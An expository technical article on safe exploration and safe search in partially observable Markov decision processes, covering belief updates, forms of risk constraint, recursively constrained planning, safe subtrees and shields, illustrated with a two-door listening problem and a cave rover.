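# Safe Exploration and Safe Search Under Partial Observability

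## Background: acting, exploring and searching when the state is hidden

Safe exploration and safe search are problems in sequential decision-making, the study of agents that act repeatedly and receive a signal after each action. In both, the agent has to reach a target, or learn how to reach it, while keeping the probability of a disaster below a stated limit. Under partial observability, the agent never sees the true state of its world, so it has to judge the danger of an action from incomplete evidence.

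*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot finding its way around an office building. The robot sometimes overshoots when it turns and sometimes mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction, so even with a correct map it cannot be sure where it is. If one corridor ends in an open stairwell, moving forward may be harmless in one place and destroy the robot in another, and its sensors may give the same reading in both.

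### The model

The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which came out of operations research. It has these parts:

- a finite set S of states, one of which is the true state at each moment;
- a finite set A of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a finite set of observations, with an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent receives observation o when action a has led to s′;
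- a probability distribution over the states in which a run may start.

The model is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and the action. If the agent sees the state directly instead of receiving observations, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP).

Kaelbling and colleagues add a reward for each action in each state, and their agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Work on safety also defines a target set of states, which the agent must reach, and an avoid set, which it must not enter. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, treat both sets as absorbing, meaning that an agent that enters one stays there.

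A very small POMDP can show most of the difficulties. An agent stands in front of two closed doors. The target is behind one door and a fatal hazard is behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Listening doesn't change the state, but it produces a report, "hazard on the left" or "hazard on the right", which is correct with probability 0.85. Opening either door ends the run.

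The example adapts the "tiger" problem from the POMDP literature, which *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman) uses to show an agent acting purely to gain information. In the tiger problem, the game restarts each time the agent opens a door, with the tiger placed afresh, so a wrong choice brings only a penalty. The important change here is that a wrong choice ends the game permanently.

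### Histories and policies

A history is the sequence of actions taken and observations received so far, and a policy maps each history to an action or a probability distribution over actions. All possible histories form a tree that branches at each history, first on the action and then on the observation. The agent chooses the action but not the observation, so a plan must say what to do after every observation that may follow its actions. Kaelbling and colleagues draw such a plan as a "policy tree", with one action at each node and one branch for each observation.

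With |A| actions and |Ω| observations, the tree can hold (|A| × |Ω|)ᵗ histories of length t. Even an agent that only listens at the two doors has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories after ten reports.

A policy that reacts only to the latest observation takes far less computation than one that also uses earlier observations. But Cassandra and colleagues point out that several states may look identical and yet require different actions, so even the best policy that uses only the latest observation can perform arbitrarily badly. In the two-door problem, an agent that remembers only the last report can never bring its risk below 0.15, however long it listens, while one that also remembers earlier reports can do much better.

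### The belief and its update

What the agent needs to remember is less than the whole history. The belief b is the probability distribution over states given the history, and it changes by Bayes' rule. After action a and observation o the new belief in state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over all states s is the probability that the action led to s′, before taking the observation into account. This is multiplied by O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o if action a led to s′. The denominator is the total probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs sum to one.

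Suppose the first report at the two doors is "hazard on the left". Listening changes no state, so the prediction step leaves the even odds alone. The weights are 0.5 × 0.85 for a hazard on the left and 0.5 × 0.15 for one on the right. After rescaling, the probability that the hazard is behind the right-hand door, the one the agent would now open, is 0.15. If a second report agrees with the first, it becomes

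0.15² / (0.15² + 0.85²) = 0.0225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.030

The denominator, 0.745, is also the probability that two reports agree. They conflict with probability 0.255, and the belief then returns to even odds. A third report that agrees with the first two would lower the risk to about 0.0055.

These figures depend only on how many more reports there are of one kind than of the other, so the 1,024 possible histories of ten listens produce only eleven different beliefs. In general, an agent with the correct belief learns nothing more about the current state from also knowing the history. Kaelbling and colleagues express this by calling the belief a "sufficient statistic".

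In their version of the tiger problem, the reward is 10 for opening the right door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for each listen. Starting from even odds, the best policy is to listen until one side leads by two reports. By the arithmetic above, the risk of then opening the tiger's door is 0.030. When they cut the reliability of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the best policy waits for a lead of five, and the same calculation gives a risk of about 0.043. Both risks follow from the rewards and the reliability of listening, so a designer who wants a particular limit on the risk has to impose it separately.

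### Keeping only the possible states

The Bayesian update needs every transition and observation probability. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, call this "a strong assumption", and for some purposes an agent can do without it. The belief support is the set of states to which the belief gives positive probability. If B is the current support, then after action a and observation o the new one is

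B′ = { s′ : O(s′, a, o) > 0, and T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B }

The numbers have gone. The agent only has to know which transitions and observations are possible, in other words the graph of the POMDP.

In a corridor of four cells, an agent can work out where it is from the support alone, without using probabilities. The third cell is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look alike. The agent starts in one of those three, with equal probability, and moves east. In Cassandra and colleagues' version, every move succeeds. After one step without seeing the goal, the agent must be in the second or fourth cell. After two, it must be in the fourth, so the support has shrunk to a single state.

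Kaelbling and colleagues let each move go the wrong way with probability 0.1. After the agent tries to move east twice and doesn't observe the goal, its belief is 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736 on the first, second and fourth cells. The agent is now much more certain of its position, but the support of its belief still contains all three cells, as it did at the start.

So the support is the right tool for determining whether something can happen at all. Junges and colleagues study policies that never enter the avoid set and reach the target with probability one. They rely on the fact that whether a belief allows such a policy depends only on its support. The number of supports is finite, unlike the number of beliefs, but it can grow exponentially with the number of states.

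The support is much less helpful in the two-door problem. Either report can come from either state, so both states remain possible no matter how long the agent listens. This would hold even if the reports were correct 99.99% of the time.

The graph must also be known in advance or inferred from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its method in both cases, for fully observed models. When the learner infers the graph from sampled transitions, the method needs a stated minimum probability for any possible transition. Some such minimum is hard to avoid, because without it the learner can't tell whether a transition missing from the data is impossible or merely rare.

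### Search and exploration

An agent can learn what its actions do by trying them in the world or in a model. The two are very different for safety, although the algorithms may look much the same.

Search takes place in a model. Silver and Veness describe the best-known form for POMDPs in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. Before each real action, their planner runs many simulations, hundreds of thousands a second in practice. Each simulation starts from a state drawn from the current belief and plays forward through a tree of histories. The planner scores each history by the average return of the simulations that pass through it. After the agent takes a real action and receives an observation, the planner keeps the part of the tree that matches them, discards the rest and searches again.

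Disasters in simulated branches harm nobody, and the planner has to simulate some to estimate how likely they are. If it simulates opening the right-hand door 10,000 times after one report of "hazard on the left", about 1,500 runs will end in disaster, which gives an estimated risk of about 0.15. Search is safe if the chosen action meets the safety requirement, no matter how many simulated runs end in disaster.

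Exploration takes place in the real environment, usually because nobody has a good enough model to search in, so mistakes have real consequences. Carr and colleagues therefore define safe learning as a requirement that every policy the learner uses during training, not just the last, satisfy the safety constraint. The last policy should also earn as much reward as possible.

The word "exploration" can mislead here because the trials it describes may happen only in simulation. The planner of Silver and Veness gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, which is normally called exploration, but it tries them inside a simulator. Likewise, much of the published research on safe exploration trains simulated robots. *SafeExplorer* (2026) keeps a recovery policy as a permanent fallback and reports between 2.0 and 21.3 times fewer falls during training on three simulated machines, including the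 training of the recovery policy. It also warns that fewer falls in simulation do not guarantee safety in the real world. Such results seem best read as evidence of how a method might behave where falls matter, since the simulated falls do no harm.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from rewards by trial and error, so it normally has to try actions whose results it does not know. Often it picks them at random, but some methods are more systematic. The R-max algorithm, for instance, gives every poorly known transition a bonus equal to the highest reward in the model. An agent that explores this way would favor opening a door because it had never opened it before.

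Exploring freely is reasonable if the learner can always recover from its mistakes. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the strong guarantees of most exploration algorithms rely on ergodicity, the assumption that some policy can reach any state from any other. They object that most physical systems would break before exploring very much. Their example is a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash.

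The theory of regret, the gap between the reward a learner receives and what the best policy would have received, often makes the same assumption. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume all mistakes are recoverable and essentially try every behaviour. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) identifies a less obvious form of the assumption. Some definitions of regret compare the learner only with the best it could still do after its earlier errors, so a learner can cause an irreversible catastrophe early on and still have low regret if it acts well afterwards.

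In general, no algorithm can do without such an assumption. Without the listening action in the two-door problem, any learner that opens a door dies with probability one half on its first trial. The learner needs something more, such as prior knowledge, evidence it can gather safely or a supervisor who can answer questions.

### Why hidden state makes this worse

A learner that can observe the full state learns something about a state when it survives an action there, and it recognises that state when it returns. It can't rely on this when the state is hidden, because a safe state and a fatal one may produce the same observation. Carr and colleagues give the example of switching on a light, which is useful and safe in most situations but not during a gas leak. A learner that has used the switch a hundred times without incident will conclude that it is harmless, which is wrong when there is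 a leak. Similarly, an agent that found the target behind the left door in one run knows nothing about what is behind that door in the next.

Starting again from a known position is also harder. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour prove in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets* that an agent can obtain the best possible long-run average reward without being reset, provided that every state can be reached from every other. The agent approximates a reset by following a fixed "homing" strategy, which can be a random walk. The strategy brings any two starting beliefs closer together on average, and repeating it shrinks the difference geometrically. If one pass halves the difference, ten passes leave less than a thousandth of it. The agent gets only near a fixed belief, but it doesn't know what that belief is and can't identify the state it is in. The proof no longer applies if one of the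 states is fatal and permanent, because no other state can be reached from it. A random walk could also lead the agent into that state.

Finally, harmless observations may not reveal what the agent needs to know to act safely. Suppose the agent at the two doors thinks its hearing is equally likely to be right 85% of the time or wrong 85% of the time, and the hazard is equally likely to be on either side. Every sequence of reports then has the same probability whether its hearing is good or bad. A long run of "hazard on the left" could mean good hearing and a hazard on the left, or bad hearing and a hazard on the right. However long the agent listens, the risk of opening either door stays at one half. It can tell whether its hearing is good only by opening a door or by being told by someone who has already tested it.

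## Stating the safety requirement

The requirement "keep the probability of disaster below 0.05" is ambiguous. The limit could apply to a single action or to a whole run. It could also apply only on average, which would let the agent exceed it after bad news, or it could apply whatever the agent observes. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common ways of writing such a constraint for fully observed models and find little earlier work on how they relate.

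The table lists six requirements that matter when the state is hidden from the agent. For each requirement, the last column gives the smallest average number of listens before the agent may open a door in the two-door example. These numbers assume a cost of 1 for a disaster and a limit of 0.05 where the requirement has one.

| Requirement | Formula | Listens at the doors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | E[Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ĉ | 2.41 (with γ = 1) |
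| Run-level limit | Pr(the run ever enters the avoid set) ≤ δ | 2.41 |
| Per-step limit | Pr(the action chosen at step t leads into the avoid set, given the history) ≤ ε, for every t | 2.68 |
| History-level limit | Pr(the run later enters the avoid set, given history h and the action chosen there) ≤ δ, for every reachable h | 2.68 |
| Anytime cost bound | Pr(c₁ + … + cₜ ≤ B for every t) = 1 | never opens a door (B < 1) |
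| Zero risk | Pr(the run ever enters the avoid set) = 0 | never opens a door |

### Limits on expected cost

A constrained POMDP is a POMDP with a cost C(s, a) for each action in each state and an upper limit ĉ on the expected total discounted cost, starting from the initial belief. The discount factor γ is at most one, and values below one give later costs less weight.

This formulation is attractive because cost has the same mathematical form as reward. If both use the same discount, a planner can subtract λ times the cost from the reward, solve the resulting unconstrained problem, and adjust λ until the expected cost is within the limit. Sometimes the best policy must choose randomly between two such solutions.

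Limiting the average makes sense for energy use, where a run that uses little makes up for one that uses a lot. It is much less suitable for damage that must not pass a certain point. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares an average limit with a strict one on a small model in which going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends both. If damage must never exceed 5 units, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the expected damage must stay within 5, a policy that goes left with probability 5/6 at each step earns the same reward on average, but one run in six does no damage and about 13% do more than ten units.

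If a disaster can happen only once, a designer can make the expected cost equal its probability by assigning a cost of 1 on entering the avoid set and 0 afterwards, without discounting. Discounting breaks the equality. With γ = 0.99, a disaster at step 100 has a discounted cost of only 0.366, so a limit of 0.05 on expected cost would permit a disaster at that step with a probability of about 0.137.

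### Limits per run, per step and per history

A run-level limit bounds the probability of disaster over the whole run, as estimated at the start. This suits an operator who sends out many identical machines and wants to know how many to expect back.

A per-step limit is easier to enforce because the agent has to look only one action ahead, but the risk accumulates over a run. If every step carries a risk of 0.01 for an agent that has survived so far, the risk over 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. One of the formulas that Wachi and colleagues list is even weaker, because it bounds the expected cost of each step over all runs, including those that have already failed. One percent of all runs could then fail at each step, leaving none after 100 steps. Keeping the risk of the whole run within 0.05 would require a per-step limit of about 0.0005. An agent that looks only one action ahead can also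 enter a state that is safe to enter but dangerous to leave by any action.

A history-level limit covers all the risk still ahead, so it rules out the trap. It applies separately at every history the agent can reach, including the empty history at the start. A policy that meets a history-level limit therefore also meets the run-level limit with the same δ, but a policy can meet the run-level limit and still violate the history-level one.

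Suppose δ = 0.05 and the agent is trying to open one of the two doors after as few listens as possible. After one report the risk is 0.15, which exceeds the history-level limit. The agent must wait until one side leads by two reports, which lowers the risk to 0.030. Each pair of reports agrees with probability 0.745 and otherwise cancels out, so this takes 2/0.745 ≈ 2.68 listens on average.

That leaves part of the 0.05 unused. Under a run-level limit the agent can spend the rest by opening a door after a single report in a fraction q of runs and waiting for a lead of two in the others. The limit requires

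0.15q + 0.030(1 − q) ≤ 0.05

so q can be about 0.165, or 17% of runs. The average number of listens falls to 1 + 0.835 × 1.685 ≈ 2.41, and the risk rises to exactly 0.05. After the first report, a weighted coin decides whether the agent takes a risk of 0.15 or goes on listening. (This is why the history-level limit has to apply to the action the agent settles on. Before the coin toss, the average risk after one report is 0.05, and the gamble would pass.)

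Which rule is better seems to depend on who bears the risk. An operator with 1,000 such agents expects to lose 50 under the run-level rule and 30 under the history-level rule. If the operator can accept 50 losses, the run-level rule is better because it finishes the work sooner. Someone whose life depends on one particular agent would object if it opened a door at a risk of 0.15 when a little more listening would cut the risk to 0.030.

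A history-level limit can also be impossible to meet when a run-level limit is not. Suppose the agent permanently loses its hearing after the first report in one run out of ten. In those runs it can only open a door at a risk of 0.15 or wait forever. A run-level limit of 0.05 still lets it open a door in every run, because the overall risk is 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.030 ≈ 0.042. No policy can open a door in every run and meet the history-level limit.

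### Why an optimal plan can turn reckless

Bellman's principle of optimality holds that, whatever has happened so far, the rest of an optimal policy is optimal for the problem the agent now faces. Dynamic programming relies on this principle to solve later decisions first and use those solutions to work out earlier ones. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker et al., 2023) shows that the principle fails for constrained POMDPs.

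Their example is a rover in a cave whose expected cost must not exceed 5. Tunnel A is rocky with probability one half, and driving over rocks causes wheel damage with a cost of 10. At the start, the rover can commit to an alternative route with a cost of 5 and a reward of 10. Or it can approach tunnel A, observe the terrain with 80% accuracy, and then choose a tunnel. Going through A has a reward of 12 and an expected cost of 8 if the rover has observed rocks, or 2 if it has not. The two observations are equally likely, so the average cost is 5, which meets the limit, and the optimal policy goes through tunnel A whatever the rover observes.

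In half of all runs, the rover drives into a tunnel with an expected cost of 8, although another route would have kept that cost within 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". The rover's belief and its costs so far don't determine whether tunnel A is permitted. That also depends on the plan's expected cost after the other observation, in a branch the rover can no longer reach.

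Replanning after each observation makes the rover turn away from the rocks, but the rover approached tunnel A for a reward that it now forgoes half the time. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, the original plan earned 12.00 on average and the replanned version 6.12, while committing to the alternative route at the start earned 10.00. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, likewise criticize planners that enforce a constraint only at the root of the search tree, because the actions planned for later steps differ from those the robot will take.

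Forbidding random choices doesn't solve this, since the rover's policy has none. An agent at the doors doesn't need the coin either. It could open a door after three reports if the first two conflict and the third is "hazard on the left", and otherwise wait for a lead of two. It would then open early in about 13% of runs, and its overall risk of 0.045 would be within the limit.

Limits on probability can have the same effect as limits on expected cost. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, give an example with a single decision. The agent can either try, which costs 1 and succeeds half the time, or not try, which costs nothing and always fails. If it must succeed with probability at least 0.25, the only optimal policy is to toss a fair coin to decide whether to try.

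Their remedy is to count only the costs of successful runs, so that a policy can no longer lower its cost by failing on purpose. Always trying then becomes one of the optimal policies, and it succeeds half the time. In a simulated delivery task with a required success rate of 0.6, this change lowered the average cost of a successful run from 21.8 to 19.7. But the limit still applies to the run as a whole, so the risk after any one history can be as high as before.

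### Recursively constrained POMDPs

Ho and colleagues propose to impose the cost ceiling at every history the policy can reach:

W(h) + γᵗ V(h) ≤ ĉ

W(h) is the expected cost of the actions already taken, and V(h) is the expected cost of those still to come. An equivalent way to enforce the requirement is to keep a running allowance d, which starts at ĉ and becomes (d − C(b, a)) / γ after action a at belief b. In the cave, the rover has incurred no cost when it observes rocks, so its allowance is still 5 and it must not enter tunnel A.

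In the door example, opening a door after a single report would use 0.15, but the allowance is only 0.05. Deciding by coin toss doesn't avoid this, because the constraint applies to the action the agent actually takes. For the same reason, if any policy meets the constraint, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Bellman's principle also holds again if the planner treats the belief and the remaining allowance together as the state.

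The running allowance makes this rule stricter than one that resets the limit at each new plan. Suppose an agent comes to ten shortcuts in turn, each with a risk of 0.05. If it replans after each one with a fresh limit of 0.05, it can take all ten, at a total risk of 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. Under the recursive rule, the first shortcut uses up the whole allowance, even if the agent survives it.

The recursive algorithm earns less reward and needs more computation than a standard algorithm for constrained POMDPs. Average reward fell from 12.00 with the standard algorithm to 10.00 with the recursive one in the cave, from 1.61 to 1.03 in a larger version with three tunnels, and from 10.78 to 6.61 in a task of collecting rock samples. The standard algorithm exceeded the running allowance in between 36% and 75% of runs, depending on the task, and the recursive one never did. The standard algorithm was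 not designed to respect that allowance, so these rates are best read as a measure of how common the reckless behaviour is.

The search is larger because the same belief with two different allowances counts as two situations. Ho and colleagues tested the effect of this by setting the cost limit so high that it no longer constrained the planner. On a rock-sampling task with 3,201 states, their algorithm had reached a reward of 15.3 after 1,000 seconds, against 24.0 for a planner without constraints. Their algorithm may also fail to terminate on some problems. It limits an expected cost, although they think that limits on probability would benefit from the same recursion. A planner can also divide a run-level limit among the branches in advance, giving each history its own share.

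### Getting a probability from a cost limit

Many learning algorithms accept only limits on cumulative cost, so designers often try to express a probabilistic requirement in that form, commonly by counting the steps that the agent spends in unsafe states. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that such a limit can allow violations in every run. For instance, if at least 95% of steps must be safe on average, a policy may spend five steps of every 100-step run in the avoid set, and the probability that a run stays safe is then zero.

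A tighter threshold fixes this. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so it is enough to keep that number at or below δ. For a run of T + 1 steps, this means the expected share of safe steps must be at least 1 − δ/(T + 1), which is 0.9995 for δ = 0.05 and 100 steps.

This threshold guarantees the desired probability but can be far too strict. If each failed run spends 20 steps in unsafe states, the threshold allows only 0.25% of runs to fail, not 5%. Chen and colleagues prove that the reward lost to this strictness is at most λδT/(T + 1), where λ measures how much reward the agent would gain if the constraint were slightly looser. The loss disappears at δ = 0, where the two formulations coincide. The bound is loosest for systems that are hard to keep safe.

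The mismatch arises because the cost grows with the time the agent spends in unsafe states. If the avoid set is absorbing, applying the cost only on entry removes the mismatch, as described above. If the agent can leave the unsafe states, its state must also record whether it has ever been in one.

Chen and colleagues propose to constrain the probability of a safe run directly. Policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy by small changes to its parameters, had no formula for how such a change affects this probability, so they derive one. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard statistical identity to derive a formula for a wider class of constraints. In outline, the learner runs its policy many times, scores each run 1 if every state in it was safe and 0 otherwise, and makes the actions in the safe runs more likely.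 This needs no hand-made cost function, but each run yields only one binary score, so when one run in a thousand fails, the learner needs thousands of runs to detect a difference between two policies. Both methods also assume that the learner observes the state.

### Bounds that must always hold

Some limits must always hold, not just on average or with high probability. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2024) study a budget B that the accumulated cost must not exceed at any moment of any run. Their main example is fuel. The bound has to hold throughout because refuelling counts as a negative cost, so a route whose total cost is within the budget could still leave the car stranded halfway.

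An agent under such a bound must remember how much of its budget it has used. Otherwise, it has to be too cautious when it has used little or risk exceeding the budget when it has used a lot. McMahan and Zhu therefore add the running total to the state, remove every action that could push the total over B, and solve the resulting ordinary MDP. *Saute RL* (2022) also augments the state to handle constraints that must hold with probability one.

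As in the recursive case, random choices bring no advantage. The problem is hard in general because it includes the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items within a weight limit. Each decision is whether to take an item, with its weight as the cost and its value as the reward. With two budgets, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. The method remains practical when costs are coarse enough that few different totals can occur.

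McMahan and Zhu's agent sees each cost as it arises, but a rover that can't tell how badly it has damaged its wheels would have to assume the worst total cost consistent with its history. Ho and colleagues reject worst-case constraints for POMDPs as overly conservative, because the state is always somewhat uncertain.

Zero risk is the special case in which a disaster has a cost and the budget is zero. Its advantage is that the agent needs only the belief support. In the two-door example, however, listening never shrinks the support, so the agent is not allowed to open either door and stays safe but never reaches the target. Zero risk is useful where observations can rule a hazard out completely.

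### The final policy and the policies used in training

A designer can apply any of these requirements to the final policy alone or, as safe exploration requires, to every policy used in training. Applying it to the final policy is enough if the learner trains in an accurate simulator, but Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) note in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that such simulators are rare for tasks such as driving. Their version of safe exploration allows no violation at any step, and they don't let the learner avoid one by stopping the run just before it happens.

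When the risk limit is positive, a guarantee covering all the intermediate policies usually holds only with some probability, because the learner has to estimate their risk from samples. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy is safe, the next K policies exceed the limit by no more than a small margin, with a confidence that falls linearly as K grows. The margin comes from errors in the estimates. It shrinks as the number of runs per update grows, down to a floor set by any bias in the estimation method. A designer can compensate by tightening the limit by the size of the margin. Mestres and colleagues also trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, but they acknowledge that the practical version of their method doesn't meet all the assumptions of the proof.

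Guaranteeing that every policy meets its risk limit does not determine how many disasters training will cause. If each policy has a 0.05 risk of disaster per run, a learner has a 64% chance of at least one disaster within 20 runs. To keep the risk of any disaster below 0.05 over 1,000 training runs at the doors, the agent would need a risk of at most 0.00005 in each run. It can reach that level by waiting for a lead of six reports, which takes about 8.6 listens per run, compared with 2.7 for a lead of two.

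## Safe subtrees of histories that still reach the target

An agent that only has to carry out a plan needs one safe policy, but a planner that is still searching, or a learner that is still exploring, needs a set of histories, each with its allowed actions. Within this set, it can choose freely among the allowed actions without violating the safety requirement. "Safe subtree" is a descriptive name for such a set, not a standard one, although the literature has close equivalents.

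### The definition

Let A(h) be the set of actions that the agent may take at history h, and call a history unfinished if the run has not yet ended there. Part of the history tree is a safe subtree if it meets five conditions:

1. It contains the empty history at the root and, for each of its histories, every prefix and the actions that lead from one prefix to the next.
2. Every unfinished history has at least one allowed action.
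3. If a is an allowed action at h and observation o may follow it, then the subtree also contains the history h, a, o.
4. No policy that keeps to the allowed actions exceeds the risk limit.
5. From every unfinished history, some finite sequence of allowed actions and possible observations leads to the target.

In the two-door example with a risk limit of 0.05, one safe subtree lets the agent listen at any time and open the door the reports favor once reports for one side outnumber those for the other by at least two. No policy in this subtree has a risk above 0.030. The target also always remains reachable, because enough further reports for one side would give that side a lead of two.

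The third condition stops a planner from keeping only the histories with favorable observations. If the planner dropped the histories in which the first two reports conflict, it would seem that two listens are always enough.

Junges and colleagues define similar objects for the case of zero risk, using sets of belief supports instead of sets of histories. A set is "deadlock-free" if every support in it has an action that keeps the agent inside the set whatever it observes, which corresponds to conditions 2 and 3. A set is "productive" if every support in it has a finite path to the target using only actions that can't take the agent out of the set, which adds condition 5. Every productive set is deadlock-free, because an agent that has reached the target stays there.

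The allowed actions form a permissive policy, which gives the agent a set of actions in each situation and lets it choose among them. The shield that Junges and colleagues build is a permissive policy that allows an action only if all its possible outcomes stay inside the winning region.

### Safe, but never at the target

The door example shows why condition 5 is needed. At zero risk, the agent can listen forever but can never open a door. The resulting subtree is risk-free and deadlock-free, but it isn't productive because it contains no path to the target.

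Even in a productive set, an agent can keep putting off the action that would make progress. Junges and colleagues therefore require the agent to be fair, meaning that it takes every allowed action infinitely often in any support it visits infinitely often. They prove that any fair policy that obeys the shield reaches the target with probability one. A policy is fair if it always gives each allowed action some fixed minimum probability, which they note is true of most policies in reinforcement learning.

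This result relies on the number of supports being finite. In an infinite tree of histories, every history may have a path to the target even as the probability of reaching it keeps falling. Suppose the agent may open a door only after at least ten reports, and only if the lead is at least nine-tenths of the number of reports. From any history, a long enough streak of agreeing reports would satisfy this rule. But when reports are 85% reliable, the lead settles at about seven-tenths of the number of reports, so most runs never satisfy it. A designer who works with histories would need a stronger condition than condition 5, such as a fixed minimum probability of reaching the target within a fixed number of steps.

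An earlier form of the reachability condition requires the agent to be able to return to its starting state. Moldovan and Abbeel accept an exploration policy if, when the agent is recalled at a random moment, some return policy would bring it back with at least a set probability, such as 0.98. They don't require certainty, because there is nearly always a small chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system.

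They also give counterexamples to three simpler definitions, and all three matter for hidden states:

- Listing safe states and actions is not enough. In their example, a safe policy and an unsafe one pass through the same state, and the unsafe one repeats a risky action there until it ends up somewhere it can't leave. Safety depends on how often the agent takes the risk, so it is a property of policies.
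- It is not enough that a way back exists in every possible world. If the way back is through one state in one world and through another state in the other, an agent that doesn't know which world it is in may be unable to return. The doors have the same structure, since there is always a safe door but the agent doesn't know which it is.
- Averaging the possible worlds into one model is not enough either. It can turn a fixed unknown into a fresh coin toss at each step, so that an agent seems bound to succeed if it tries often enough, when in one of the worlds it would fail every time.

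Deciding whether an acceptable policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to check. They use the averaged model but subtract a penalty at each step for the uncertainty about that step, and they prove that the result never overstates the chance of getting home. The planner first finds the best return policy and then the best exploration policy that satisfies the condition. This makes it somewhat too cautious. In one grid world, a move was safe with probability 0.8, but the method overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two and made the move only when the required probability of safety was 0.6 or lower.

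They also tested the method on a 2 km by 1 km terrain map of Mars, with a simulated rover that could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. They measured how much the rover learned in 15,000 steps by how far the entropy of its height map fell. An unconstrained explorer soon got stuck in a crater, and its entropy fell by 3,214. With a required return probability of 0.98, entropy fell by 7,680, and with 0.70, the loosest of the three settings they tried, it fell by 35,975, so the constraint helped exploration here. When they applied the 0.98 requirement to the averaged model without the penalty, the rover did as badly as with no constraint.

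Being able to return home is different from being able to reach a target. An agent that listens at the doors forever meets the return condition because it never leaves home, while an agent that opens the right door completes its task but fails the condition because it can't come back.

### Why there may be no largest safe subtree

Condition 4 requires every policy inside the subtree to be safe. A weaker version would require only that the subtree contain some safe policy. If the subtree lets the agent open a door after a single report, it still contains a safe policy, which is to wait for a lead of two, but it also contains a policy that opens a door after the first report, at a risk of 0.15. The weaker version may be enough for a planner that will pick the policy and check its risk, but a learner that picks its own actions needs Condition 4.

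When the allowed risk is zero, a designer can get from the weaker version to the stronger one by deleting every action after which the agent can no longer be sure of both avoiding disaster and reaching the target. This excludes no acceptable policy, because no policy that meets the requirement uses such an action. The remaining histories form the largest safe subtree, which contains every other safe subtree.

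When the allowed risk is zero, merging two safe subtrees gives another safe subtree, so merging all of them gives the largest. The merged subtree allows an action wherever either original does. No allowed action can lead to disaster, since none could before. Every history keeps its path to the target, and every possible observation is still covered. Junges and colleagues prove the corresponding result for belief supports, where two winning policies for different supports always combine into one that wins from both. They note that a largest region may not exist under limits on probability.

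The doors show what goes wrong when the limit is positive. Start with the subtree that allows opening at a lead of two, and take a run-level limit of 0.05. As described earlier, the agent can also open a door when the first two reports conflict and the third is "hazard on the left", which brings the risk only to about 0.045. By symmetry, it is the same if the subtree makes this exception only for "hazard on the right". If it makes both exceptions, the risk rises to

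0.745 × 0.030 + 0.255 × 0.15 ≈ 0.061

Each exception is safe by itself, but the two together are not, so the different safe subtrees here can't be merged into a single largest one.

### The impossibility theorem

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) develop this observation into a theorem about shields in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. Their shield receives the history and the agent's proposed choice, which may be a probability distribution over actions, and either passes the choice on or replaces it. Ideally, a shield would make every policy safe and never interfere with a policy that was already safe. At a risk limit of zero, the classical shield, which allows only the safest actions, does both. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with only five states for which no shield does both.

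Their example limits the probability of disaster to 0.5. A run goes left or right with equal probability, and in each branch the agent can take a harmless action or a fatal one. Taking the fatal action in only one branch causes a disaster in half of all runs, which is within the limit, but taking it in both always causes a disaster.

Suppose a run has gone left and the agent proposes the fatal action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with a safe policy, the one that takes the fatal action only on the left. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the fatal action in runs that go right, because otherwise it would allow a policy that takes the fatal action in both branches. But then it interferes with the policy that takes the fatal action only on the right, which is just as safe.

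The limit applies to the whole tree, but the shield has access to only one path through it. Whether the fatal action on the left is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done on the right, which cannot be determined from the current run.

The two-branch example can be adapted to other risk limits by adding a random first step. For a limit of 0.05, the run enters the example with probability 0.05, ends in disaster immediately with probability 0.025, and otherwise ends safely. The total risk is then at most 0.05 exactly when the risk inside the example is at most 0.5.

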